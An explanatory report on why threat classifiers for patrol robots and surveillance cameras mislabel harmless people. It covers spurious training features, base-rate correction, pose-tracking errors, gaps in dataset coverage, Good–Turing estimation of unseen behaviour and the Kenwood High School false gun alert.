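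In the father's case, the robot also needs to check whether the unusual behaviour is dangerous. *Beyond Hazard Resemblance* (2026) describes such a check for surveillance video. It compares a scene with written descriptions of both a hazard and its harmless look-alikes. For violence, the look-alikes include controlled contact in sport, dance or a staged performance. For trespass, they include a courier or tourist on a visible access path. Someone still has to list the look-alikes in advance, and may well leave out sledges if they write the list in summer.

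### Features that accompanied threats in training

A classifier can treat darkness as evidence of danger if most of the threats in its training data happened at night. Suppose 80% of the threat clips and 20% of the harmless clips are dark. A classifier that treats darkness as independent evidence will multiply the odds of a threat by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A woman who would score 0.30 by day has odds of 3 to 7. At night her odds become 12 to 7, which is a score of 0.63, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.60 labels her a threat. If harmless people on the site come at night as often as dangerous ones do, the right multiplier is 1. This error can occur even when the training data contain many women and many dark car parks, if they lack examples of harmless women in dark car parks.

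Violence classifiers for fixed cameras lose much of their accuracy when the footage changes. In *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance*, Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a small network on one set of security-camera clips. The three versions were about 99% accurate on unseen clips from that set and 63% to 70% accurate on two other sets. The AUC also fell, from 1.000 to between 0.705 and 0.843, so changing the threshold would not have restored the lost accuracy. Adding data from other sets didn't necessarily help. One version scored 82.8% on the RWF-2000 set whether it was trained on that set alone or on all three.

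The datasets differ in viewpoint, lighting, compression and style of movement, among other things, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences the networks relied on. Coşkun and colleagues report overall accuracy, not false alarms, so some of the drop in accuracy comes from missed fights.

Misleading features can enter a dataset through the way people assemble it. *Hoi2Anomaly* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines 5,096 threatening still images from XD-Violence, a video dataset, with 4,971 normal ones from COCO, a general photograph collection. A model could do well on such data by telling video frames from photographs. The paper's model reached an AUC of 0.93 on the collection, against 0.75 for GPT-4o, which had no training on it. The paper's model may be better at recognising threats, or it may have learned the difference between the sources, which GPT-4o had no chance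 to learn. Including normal frames from XD-Violence would have helped to separate these explanations.

*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) describes a similar problem, which the researchers caught before their final results. They told an image model to make people in photographs look "innocent" or "criminal", and could then tell the two sets apart with about 97% accuracy. They then found that the "criminal" pictures had police placards and mugshot backgrounds, which would explain the accuracy even if the faces were no different, so they rewrote the instruction to forbid such props.

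Designers sometimes add a misleading feature by hand. The robbery detector in *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* rates whichever of two people has the skeleton that moves more as the more probable aggressor, on the assumption that thieves move more abruptly. But a victim who leaps back may well move more than the thief.

Changing one thing at a time can show whether a classifier relies on a feature. *ALBAR* (2025), which deals with action recognition in general, uses two such tests. One replaces the background of a clip. The other repeats a single frame so that nothing moves, and a model that still recognizes the action must be using something other than motion. *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) generates surveillance videos that keep the background of a violent scene but show people walking normally,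 so a system that raises an alarm on them is reacting to the background.

As with Beery's raccoons, the direct remedy is data that break the association, here harmless people in hoods at night and thieves in daylight. Another is to give the classifier only skeletons, so that it cannot react to a hood or the colour of the sky. According to *SynPanZ* (2026), a paper on tracking chimpanzees that also summarises research on humans, reliable skeletons make recognition considerably more robust to backgrounds and lighting. But skeletons still include some misleading features, such as running, and they leave out useful context. Sethupathy and colleagues warn that skeleton systems struggle to tell dancing from fighting, or a handshake from someone handing over a wallet.

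### Too many threats in the training data

Researchers who collect threat data often aim for equal numbers of threatening and harmless examples. Wang and colleagues' collection is 50.6% threats, and RWF-2000 is balanced between fights and other scenes. But perhaps one in 100,000 people who walk through a car park is a threat. A classifier trained on equal numbers therefore gives threat scores that are far too high, as with the visitor to the library.

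Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived the correction used there, with the example of medical studies that recruit as many patients as healthy people. Let T stand for "threat" and N for "no threat", and let π_t be the share of threats in the training data. Then

p_t(T | x) = p(x | T) π_t / p_t(x)

p_t(N | x) = p(x | N) (1 − π_t) / p_t(x)

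Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes p_t(x) and leaves the odds that the classifier has learned:

training odds = [p(x | T) / p(x | N)] × [π_t / (1 − π_t)]

Under label shift, p(x | T) / p(x | N) stays as it was and only the share of threats changes, from π_t to π, so

site odds = training odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π_t / (1 − π_t)]

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With π_t = 0.5 and π = 1/100,000, the odds at the site are 9 × (1/99,999), or about 9 in 100,000. A robot that challenged everyone who got this score would confront about 11,000 harmless people for each threat. The score would have to be 0.99999 for the person to be as likely a threat as not.

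The correction changes people's scores but not their ranking. With two classes, it is equivalent to moving the threshold, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes. A customer who has raised the threshold until the number of alarms was tolerable has therefore already made much of the correction. Inflated scores do the most harm when someone leaves the threshold at a default such as 0.5, or when a guard takes "90%" on a screen to be the true probability of a threat.

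The distortion can be large, as experiments on other kinds of data show. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) trained classifiers on five public datasets of tables, balancing the data in several ways. It measured calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, by sorting predictions into ten bands and averaging the gap between the stated and actual rates. In the most uneven dataset, where common cases outnumbered rare ones by 70 to 1, discarding common cases until the numbers were equal raised the average gap from 0.008 to 0.395.

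Liu blames this mostly on having only about 50 training examples left, because a balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. But since both samples were balanced, the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of balance. A sample of 50 with the original proportions would have been a better test. In a milder case, with a ratio of 3.2 to 1, the gap still rose from 0.022 to 0.123. Meanwhile, a standard measure of success on the rare class improved slightly on average, so a team that watched only that measure would have seen only an improvement.

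The formula requires the base rate of dangerous visitors, which nobody knows exactly. Saerens and colleagues propose a way to estimate it from unlabelled data on site, but in their simulation the method estimated a true rate of 10% as 14.7%. An error of 4.7 percentage points would overstate a rate of one in 100,000 by a factor of several thousand. Liu found that the formula fails after SMOTE, which creates rare examples by blending real ones, because the created examples change what the rare class looks like. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) points out more generally that there are several ways to adjust scores to a new base rate, and that choosing between them requires an assumption about what else has changed.

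The correction also doesn't fix errors caused by extrapolation. If the arm-speed classifier was trained on equal numbers of both classes, the correction lowers the score of the man with the wasp from 0.99 to about 0.0015. But someone whose arm moves at 8 metres per second while throwing a stick for a dog has original odds of exp(13), or about 442,000 to 1, and still scores 0.82 after the correction.

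Engineers can check for inflated scores by comparing harmless people on site with harmless people in the test clips. They could also follow up everyone who scored 0.9 and count the threats, but that would take a long time with only one threat in 100,000 people. If both groups of harmless people have the same spread of scores, the base rate is probably the only thing that has changed, and the formula or a higher threshold is enough. If harmless people on site score higher, something else is wrong as well. With enough labelled examples, engineers can skip the formula and fit a new curve from scores to actual rates. Liu's version of this repair cut the average gap after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021.

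### Wrong inputs to a sound classifier

A classifier can judge every movement it receives correctly and still mislabel people if the software that tracks their movements makes mistakes. Suppose a woman is standing still with a bag on her shoulder. In one frame the pose software marks her wrist correctly, but in the next it marks a buckle on the bag, 40 centimetres away. At ten frames a second, her wrist appears to have moved at 4 metres per second, and the arm-speed classifier gives her a score of 0.99.

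Such errors can arise at many points in Sethupathy and colleagues' demonstrator. The pose software finds 17 points on each body in a flat image. Another network estimates their depth, and a further step converts them into the 25 joints that the action classifier requires. The pose software doesn't locate the hands, fingertips or thumbs, so the system places them near the closest joint it has, even though punching and pushing largely involve the hands.

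The same system sometimes mistakes a person's shadow for another skeleton. By default, it also considers every pair of people in view, however far apart they are, because actions such as pushing involve two people. It could therefore pair a man walking alone beside a sunlit wall with his own shadow and check the two for a struggle. Sethupathy and colleagues show the false skeletons but don't report how often they lead to an alert, and they didn't measure the system's accuracy.

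Missing frames can also make action recognition much less accurate. *SHARDeg* (Malzard, Mital and colleagues, 2025) tested five recognition models on skeleton recordings of 120 actions after removing frames at random, at regular intervals or in one continuous block. With the same number of frames missing, accuracy could differ by more than 40% depending on which pattern was used. At three frames a second, the model that was best on complete recordings lost to an otherwise weaker one in five out of six cases. Filling the gaps by drawing straight lines between the remaining positions improved accuracy by 40% or more in the best case. The study did not test errors in the skeletons themselves, and the actions that models wrongly reported were not always threatening ones.

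Small errors in joint position may matter less. *I see what you mean* (2025) added random jitter to the skeletons that a model uses to interpret gestures in conversation. Accuracy fell slightly, and only when the jitter was larger than current pose software typically produces. The model also receives a confidence score for each joint from the pose software, so it can learn to give less weight to doubtful joints. Random jitter is a mild test, though, because it leaves every joint roughly in place, unlike errors such as detecting a shadow as a second person.

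This mechanism is the easiest to confirm. An engineer draws the skeleton over the video, sees that the wrist is on the buckle, moves it back by hand and runs the classifier again. If the score drops, the misplaced wrist caused the error rather than the classifier, and more footage of harmless people would not have helped. Sethupathy and colleagues say that unstable points and joints that don't move together are often signs of a false skeleton, so software can do part of this check and discard such tracks. Better pose software or a second camera addresses the cause.

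It makes sense to check the input first, because an error there, such as a misplaced wrist, can look like one of the other mechanisms. In the woman's case, the score alone would suggest extrapolation, and a team that relied on it might spend a month filming people waving their arms without fixing the input error.

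## How gaps in training and sensor data arise, and how to measure them

More footage of harmless people reduces false threat labels only if it shows people, behaviour or conditions that the existing data lack. A coverage gap is a kind of person, behaviour or condition that the robot encounters in use but that is missing from the data or rare. Gaps can arise at any stage, from the choice of where to film to the position of the robot's camera. Engineers can find many of them by counting what the data contain. They can also estimate how much behaviour is missing, but not which behaviour.

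### Places, seasons and weather

*MobileOcc* (Kim, Dumont and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for robots that move among pedestrians. A robot recorded it while travelling among people on foot, so it is closer to a patrol robot's work than driving data are. But all the recordings come from one outdoor collection on a University of Texas campus, and only about a third of the 92,303 training frames contain labelled pedestrians. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the outdoor focus may limit how well results carry over to other settings, and want to add indoor spaces and bad weather. A model trained on this dataset would have many examples of students with rucksacks but probably few of people on crutches.

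Driving data are short of bad weather too. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested pedestrian-detection software on 8,311 street images from widely used driving datasets. Among the images with labelled pedestrians, they counted 277 with rain and 3,800 without, and could not tell whether it was raining in another 1,856. Fog and snow were too rare to analyse, because the cars that recorded the images had seldom driven in either. The images may fairly represent the weather on those streets, but they include too little snow to test software for a robot in northern Norway, which has to work in snow for months.

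### Children, skin tone and disability

Li and colleagues labelled 20,115 people in their images by age, and only 591 (2.9%) were children. The eight detectors they tested missed an average of 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. At night, the averages rose to 63.20% and 37.72%. The more accurate detectors had the largest relative gaps between children and adults. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed 26.06% of children, about five times the 5.24% it missed among adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already reported that an older generation of software performed clearly worse on children.

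Detectors may miss children because they are rare in the training data, but Li and colleagues suggest that size could also be a cause, since children take up fewer pixels and detectors tend to miss small figures. In that case, a sharper camera might help more than additional footage of children. Comparing children with adults who stand far enough away to look equally tall in the image could help separate the two causes. If the detectors still missed more of the children, size in the image could not be the whole explanation.

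The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. The detectors Li and colleagues tested missed similar shares of light-skinned and dark-skinned people on average (30.15% and 29.71%). But three of the four general-purpose detectors missed significantly more light-skinned people, while three of the four pedestrian detectors missed slightly more dark-skinned people, by margins that could be due to chance. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) summarises earlier studies that found worse results for darker skin, including one that tested Faster R-CNN. In Li and colleagues' test, Faster R-CNN missed 5.91% of light-skinned people and 3.30% of dark-skinned people. Versions of the same detector can differ in their training, so a buyer can't tell from either result how the one in a particular robot will perform.

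Gaps in the data also limit the test. Li and colleagues labelled skin tone only in the American dataset, for 3,513 people, 789 of them dark-skinned. The European datasets contained too few dark-skinned people for a comparison. They also list disability among the characteristics that fairness research recognises, but they test only gender, age and skin tone, which people can identify in driving images. It therefore remains unknown how often these detectors miss wheelchair users, or people in long robes or fancy dress.

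All these figures measure how often the software failed to find people, not bias in judgments of threat, which come after detection. A robot can't label someone a threat if it hasn't found them, but uneven detection can still contribute to false threat labels. If the robot finds a child in only every second or third frame, it may lose track of the child or record jerky movements that never happened. And a team that uses a detector to pick out people for its training data will collect data on fewer children than walked past.

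### How detectors decide who enters a dataset

Kim and colleagues label pedestrians by running a detector that draws a box around each one, then estimating the person's pose and fitting a three-dimensional body to it. Anyone the detector misses has no fitted body in the finished dataset. Detectors tend to miss more people in the dark. Those that Li and colleagues tested on driving images missed 18.80% of adults by day and 37.72% at night. People who are out after dark are therefore more likely to be missing from labels made this way.

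Teams can widen gaps in training data by keeping only confident detections. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. One detector, ALFNet, missed 7.17% of them when every detection counted and 60.62% with a confidence threshold of 0.75. The same change raised the miss rate of the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, from 1.20% to 10.80%. A high threshold makes training data cleaner, but it removes hard-to-see people whom the robot will still encounter.

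The detectors also missed more people who had parallel legs or straight elbows, or who stood side-on to the camera. Parallel legs usually mean that a person is standing still, so an automatically collected dataset could under-represent harmless people who are waiting quietly with their arms at their sides. Rarity probably does not explain the result for elbows, because 74.7% of the people in these images had straight elbows. Adding more people with straight elbows to the detectors' training data might not help, unless that data had a very different mix.

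Privacy law also affects who appears in the data. A model needs footage of patients, visitors and children to learn how ordinary people behave in a hospital car park, but they have good reasons not to want a security company to keep it. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* argues that data protection should be central to any rules for such weapons, partly because they depend on large-scale collection of personal data. The campaign group also warns that this collection extends to policing and border control. A patrol robot that films everyone to recognise harmless behaviour raises a similar objection.

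A team can reduce the conflict by storing skeletal poses without faces, recruiting volunteers, or generating synthetic footage. But skeletal poses leave out clothing and carried objects, and volunteers who know they are on camera may not behave as they normally would at two in the morning.

### Acted violence and labels without context

Real attacks are rare, and cameras seldom catch them clearly, so teams often use acted ones. XD-Violence, from which Wang and colleagues took their threatening images, draws partly on feature films. A film fight has to be easy to follow, so the actors swing their arms widely in full view of the camera. If the harmless clips mostly show people walking or standing, a classifier can separate the two classes by how vigorously people move. It may then label two friends play-fighting outside a pub as a threat. Real attacks would be better examples of violence, but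 adding them would not fix this error, because the data would still lack vigorous harmless behaviour.

Labels can also omit what makes an action harmless. Khoshkdahan and colleagues labelled posture automatically from joint positions, counting an elbow as bent if the forearm turned at least 90° from the line of the upper arm. They note that people with bent elbows are often holding a phone, carrying something, pushing a cart or gesturing. One label for all these activities is enough to test a pedestrian detector, but a threat classifier trained on it could not distinguish a phone call from a raised fist.

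*MobileOcc* has similar limits. It represents each person as a body without the things they carry, so a man with a walking stick and a man with a crowbar would have the same label. It also merges bicycles, motorcycles and scooters into one class of two-wheelers. That is reasonable for a robot that only needs to avoid them, but a patrol robot might need to know that someone bending over a bicycle is unlocking it, and neither label includes the lock.

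### Low cameras, darkness and hidden bodies

A patrol robot's camera is often lower than the cameras that recorded its training data. Suppose it is 50 centimetres above the ground, points straight ahead and has a vertical field of view of 60°. At a distance of 3 metres, the picture reaches a height of about 2.2 metres and includes an adult's whole upper body. At 1 metre, it reaches only 1.1 metres and cuts off the face, the chest and a hand holding a phone to an ear. The robot therefore loses much of the evidence that a person is harmless when it is close enough to frighten them.

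Legged robots also shake as they move, which adds a further problem. Shi, Wang and colleagues note in *OneOcc* that most systems for reconstructing a full three-dimensional scene assume a wheeled platform with forward-facing sensors. They designed theirs for legged robots, using a single 360-degree camera. Putting a model built for wheeled robots on a robot dog adds a coverage gap even if the place and the people stay the same.

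Person detectors can miss everyone in the dark. *AegisBench* (2026) tested detectors for search-and-rescue drones and measured their recall, the share of people present that each one found. Every detector's recall was above 74% on clean images. It fell to zero when the images lost 4.5 stops of exposure, which leaves about one twenty-third of the light. An operator who sees no detections on a night flight therefore cannot tell whether the ground is empty or the software has failed. *AegisBench* recommends thermal cameras for this reason, and some patrol robots, such as the K5, already carry them. But a thermal image lacks colour and most print, so it may not show a staff uniform or the words on a badge.

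Small onboard computers make distant people harder to detect. *RAMS* (2026) tested detectors for such computers on driving images that contained pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The smallest model, using 320-pixel-wide images, detected 24.2% of these people, while a larger model using 640-pixel images detected 59.0%. However, only 33.7% of the larger model's detections matched a real road user closely enough to count, compared with 61.9% for the smallest model. On a patrol robot, a larger model could therefore miss fewer people but mistake more shadows and signposts for people.

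*RAMS* also describes a safety rule that switches to a larger model when the current one detects a vulnerable road user. The smallest model detects so few of them that the rule does nothing in about 76% of the frames where one is present. A robot that saves footage only after detecting someone would have the same weakness, because the people it can't detect would never enter its next training set.

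People on ordinary streets are often partly hidden. In the images that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, nearly half the people had a hidden wrist, so a system that judges people by their hands would often have to guess. Some research data contain far fewer such cases. To test their method on hidden limbs, Kim and colleagues selected 1,063 frames from 3DPW, a public collection of human poses. These were about 3% of its test frames. The two sets of labels define "hidden" differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large.

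Hidden legs affect detection more than hidden faces do. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, ALFNet's miss rate was 31.7 percentage points higher for people with a hidden left ankle than for people whose left ankle was visible. For the left eye, the difference was 4.4 points. The effect may not come from the ankle itself, since a parked car that hides an ankle usually hides the knees as well. A robot may therefore be more likely to miss the woman looking for her keys between two cars, because the cars tend to hide her legs.

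### People who react to the robot

Footage from a wall camera doesn't show how people react to a robot, and those reactions change over time. In the first week of a deployment, children may run up to the robot and block its path, and someone may throw a cup at it as a joke. A year later, the same people may walk past without looking. Recordings from one month then cover the next month badly, even though only people's familiarity with the robot has changed.

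*MobileOcc* should contain some reactions to robots, because a robot recorded it, but people on a university campus may be more relaxed around research robots than a stranger in an empty car park would be around a security robot. Models that Kim and colleagues trained to estimate how pedestrians move sometimes confused walking forwards with walking backwards. If the woman stepped back from an approaching patrol robot, the same error could cause the robot to classify her as walking towards it.

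Before the classifier can learn from these reactions, a team has to collect them by running the robot among people. To be cautious, the team can switch off the warnings and alarms and let a person at a screen decide what the robot does. But people may react differently to a silent robot than to one that talks, so the team needs a second round of recording with the voice on.

### Counting values and combinations

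The simplest measure is coverage of single factors. A team lists the factors that might affect the classifier, such as light or clothing, divides each into a few values, and counts how many of those values occur in its data. By this measure, Li and colleagues' images cover both children and night, but their percentages imply that only 71 of the 591 children appeared at night. With a sample that small, a single detector's miss rate is uncertain by up to about 11 percentage points in either direction, so the gap weakens testing as well as training.

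Combinatorial coverage measures how many combinations of values occur. For combinations of *t* values, each from a different factor, it is

coverage = (different combinations of *t* values in the data) / (possible combinations of *t* values)

If *k* factors have *v* values each, the number of possible combinations of values across *t* factors is the number of ways to choose *t* of the *k* factors, multiplied by *v* to the power *t*.

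Suppose a team chooses six factors: light, distance, clothing, activity, how much of the body is visible, and how the person gets about (on foot, in a wheelchair, with a cane or pushing a pram). If each factor has four values, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations of all six. The six factors form 15 pairs with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values each, or 240 in total. They also form 20 groups of three with 64 combinations each, or 1,280 in total. Every recording has one value for each factor, so it covers 15 of the 240 pairs of values and 20 of the 1,280 triples.

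| Values combined | Possible combinations | Most that 20 recordings can cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 240 | 240 |
| 3 | 1,280 | 400 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 20 |

A team that chooses its 20 recordings carefully can cover every pair, but at most 20 × 20 = 400 triples, or 31%. If it instead recorded 20 passers-by at random, and all values were equally common and independent, it would cover about 174 of the 240 pairs on average. Real data usually cover fewer because some values are rare. Choosing recordings deliberately therefore improves coverage without requiring more of them. In principle, 64 well-chosen recordings are enough to cover every triple in this example.

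A dataset can contain every pair of factors and still lack an important combination of three. Suppose we count the correct label as a factor, and a dataset contains harmless women by day, harmless men at night, and women breaking into cars at night. Every pair among "woman", "night" and "harmless" occurs, but the data contain no harmless woman at night. The classifier needs examples of that combination to avoid treating the woman in the car park as a thief.

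Some combinations can't occur, such as a person sprinting while sitting in a wheelchair, and the team should remove them from the list of possible ones. Otherwise coverage will never reach 100%, and the team won't know which of the remaining gaps are real. The measure also counts a combination as covered after one example, which is rarely enough for a neural network. The nuScenes lidar detector that scored 0.1 on children had trained on many examples of them. It is more useful to set a minimum number of examples for each combination and measure the error rate on each important one. *AegisBench* recommends that developers report recall separately for night, smoke, dust, flood water and rain. It also recommends reporting precision, the share of detections that are correct, because glare can add false alarms as well as hide people.

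Counting coverage can't make up for an incomplete list. If nobody thought to include "carrying a sledge" or "talking to the robot", the data can cover every triple of listed items and contain neither.

### Estimating behaviour that nobody has seen

The Good–Turing estimate gives the share of future encounters that will be of kinds not yet seen, without a list of what those kinds are. Alan Turing devised the idea during wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. A patrol team would sort every encounter into a kind, such as "adult crouching beside a car", then count the singletons, which are the kinds that have occurred exactly once. If *N*₁ is the number of singletons and *n* the number of encounters, then

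chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind ≈ *N*₁ / *n*

Suppose the team has logged 10,000 encounters, and 300 kinds of encounter have occurred exactly once. The estimate is 300/10,000, so about 3% of future encounters will be of kinds the robot has never met. If it meets 1,000 people a night, about 30 of those encounters will be of new kinds.

If we remove one of the 10,000 encounters from the log at random and treat it as the next encounter, it will be new to the remaining log only if it was the only example of its kind. There are 300 such encounters, so the chance is exactly 3%.

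The algebra gives the same result. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that an encounter is of kind *i*. That kind occurs exactly once in *n* encounters with probability *n p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by *n* gives

E[*N*₁] / *n* = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the chance that an encounter is of a kind absent from the previous *n* − 1 encounters. When *n* is 10,000, the difference between this and the chance after all *n* encounters is too small to matter.

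The formula assumes that encounters are independent and that future ones come from the same distribution as past ones. Video frames are far from independent, because each person appears in many of them. A team that counted frames would find almost no singletons and conclude that almost nothing remained unseen. Counting people instead of frames removes most of the problem, though a nurse who crosses the car park every night still appears many times.

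The second assumption fails when the season or site changes. A log from October won't show December's sledges, and a log from an office car park is a poor guide to encounters in a hospital's. When a robot moves to a new site, the team can record a sample of encounters there and count directly how many are of kinds absent from the training data. The log also contains only the people the robot detected, so if its detector misses most children at night, the estimate leaves out most of what children do at night.

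The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the only kinds are "standing", "walking" and "other", each will occur thousands of times and the estimate will be zero. If kinds are defined by the colour of a person's shoes and the exact minute of the encounter, almost every encounter will be the only one of its kind and the estimate will be close to 100%. Both figures are correct for their lists, but neither is useful. The team should fix the list before it counts, because a supplier who can choose the kinds afterwards can report almost any figure. The list should separate two behaviours only if the classifier might plausibly treat them differently.

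The 3% measures how often the robot will encounter an unseen kind of person and have to rely on what it learned from other kinds. It doesn't estimate the rate of false threat labels, because the robot may still classify an unseen kind correctly. For example, a classifier may give a man carrying a cello a low threat score even if its training data included no such man.

### Whether some failures must come as a surprise

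Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that autonomous military systems will have some failures that nobody can prevent or predict. The argument runs as follows:

1. An autonomous system performs as intended only if it collects data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data from its development and testing.
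2. Conflict is harsh, dynamic, complex and adversarial, and this obstructs the collection of such data.
3. Nobody can therefore expect the system always to perform in use exactly as it did in tests.
4. Some of its failures will be both inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

A system can perform worse in use for reasons that everyone knows in advance, as when a camera stops finding people in the dark. Inferring unpredictable failure from imperfect performance therefore requires another premise, that nobody can list beforehand every way the data might fall short. This premise is plausible. With the Good–Turing estimate, for example, a team can know that about 3% of encounters will be of new kinds without being able to name any of them.

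Many of the gaps described above, such as the scarcity of children at night, are easy to foresee once someone counts the examples in the data. In UNIDIR (2021), the press release for the report, Holland Michel calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", which is therefore too strong as a description of all their failures. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* makes the more modest claim that designers accept that errors will happen without knowing exactly what they will be.

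The argument is weaker for a patrol robot than for a weapon, because most people in a car park aren't trying to defeat its sensors. But a car park is still dynamic and complex. People wear new clothes, carry new objects and crouch for new reasons, and no training set will contain every case. Over enough nights, the robot will very likely mistake some people for threats in ways nobody expected.

The best response is to accept that a classifier will sometimes fail on kinds of people missing from its training data, and to limit how often this happens and how much harm it does. Narrowing a robot's operating conditions (the places, times, people and activities for which it is approved) reduces the variety it will meet. Suppose that a robot in an open car park meets 1,000 people a night, that 30 of them are of kinds missing from the training data, and that the classifier labels one in ten of those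 30 a threat. That makes three false threat labels a night. In a locked warehouse where the robot meets 20 people a night, the same two rates would give one false label in about 17 nights, and the share of people of unseen kinds would probably be lower as well.

Limiting the consequences of an error works even when nobody has foreseen it. If a threat label can only switch on a light and alert a person who looks at the video, the robot will do little harm to the man with the cello, whatever about him confused the classifier. Holland Michel also considers policy and technical measures against unanticipated failures, so the reply is compatible with much of the report.

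Both limits have drawbacks. A customer who wants a robot for a public car park gains nothing from its good record in a locked warehouse. Someone or something must also enforce the limits on operating conditions. A robot approved only for good light must detect when the light has become too poor, and as the drone tests showed, a detector may report nobody either because the place is empty or because it has failed. A light meter or a timetable would be a safer trigger than the detector's own output. A person who has to check the video for 50 alerts an hour may approve a challenge to the man with the cello without noticing what he is carrying.

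## False alarms and misclassifications in deployed systems

Checking an alert helps only if the result reaches the people who act on it. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers correctly cancelled a false gun alert, but armed police still came. The alert came from fixed cameras, not a robot, and the software detects guns rather than dangerous people. But police will treat someone reported to have a gun as a threat.

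### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside the school with three friends for a ride home from football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. The county's schools use software from Omnilert that searches images from existing security cameras for guns. The main times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), and the details from the students' later legal complaint come from IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

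- **7:04 p.m.** The schools' safety staff received an alert about Allen. According to the complaint, it carried a confidence rating of 90%, and Omnilert's own monitoring team had looked at an image and approved it.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety officials and a police officer reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The complaint says they recognised a bag of crisps.
- **7:17 p.m.** The school's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, he called the local police station.
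- **7:21 p.m.** The police sent officers to the school, according to the complaint.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

At least six police cars arrived, IBTimes UK reports. Many of the officers had drawn their guns. The officers made the four teenagers kneel, then handcuffed and searched them, but found no gun. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes an officer's parting remark from the complaint: "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

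Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner quotes the report. The alert went to five people in the school system and ten in the police. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector noted that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who said officers had already cleared the school grounds. The inspector recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have everyone view them in the same app, and train senior staff and police twice a year.

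In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the principal had the video and photos and still overrode the cancellation. The lawsuit also alleges that the officers who came had the picture of Allen with the crisps but didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

### The hand, the bag or the light

The inspector concluded that the software had reacted to the movement of Allen's hand, including its position and angle, as well as the crisp bag. He was holding something near his hip or pocket, and it stuck out just beyond his fingers at a slight angle.

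An Omnilert spokesman blamed the unusual lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. The school district says that all alerts are "based on objects, not individuals", but an undated Omnilert press release claimed that the software recognises both a gun and "physical behavior consistent with gun violence".

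The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the hand's position was enough to trigger the alert, the training data should include more harmless people with a hand at the hip, reaching for phones, keys or wallets. If the bag's shape and colours mattered more, the data should include more objects that look like guns in poor light. Engineers could test this by refilming the scene with one change at a time: the bag in the same hand, then a phone, then nothing, and finally the bag on the bench. An alert on an empty hand would show that posture alone can set off the software.

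The case doesn't establish that a coverage gap caused the alert. Omnilert's statements don't describe the training data, so it may have included many images of students eating snacks after dark, or none. The picture may also have been hard to judge. Omnilert told The Baltimore Banner that its reviewers passed it on because it "closely resembled a gun being held". But the county's reviewers rejected the alert within two minutes, so they had enough evidence to tell that Allen was harmless. A model with better training, or one that used more of the video, might have recognized this too.

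Better training data coverage might have prevented the alert, but it could not have stopped a cancelled alert from reaching the police. Greater sensitivity would not have prevented the product's best-known miss either. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling* reports that the same system failed to detect a hidden gun in January 2025 before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) points out that video software can't identify a gun that the camera can't see. A lower alert threshold would therefore have produced more false alerts about objects such as crisps without detecting the hidden gun.

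Omnilert says its system sends anything that could be a firearm to people for review because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. That would be reasonable if a false alarm only took up a reviewer's time, but the one at Kenwood led officers to point guns at four unarmed teenagers, and a sudden movement might have got somebody killed.

### The dispute about race

Allen and his three friends are Black. The inspector general found that the software "did not show any bias", because it does not use race or gender and focuses on a moving object. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejects this finding in WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, saying that a Black person walking a dog onto the grounds on a Sunday morning would set off a false alarm, but a white woman doing so would not.

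Davis has no error rates to support his claim, but the inspector's reasoning doesn't refute it. Software can make more mistakes about one group without using race as an input. Li and colleagues tested pedestrian detectors that did not use age as an input, and the detectors still missed far more children than adults. In dim light, skin tone might affect how clearly a hand stands out from the object it holds.

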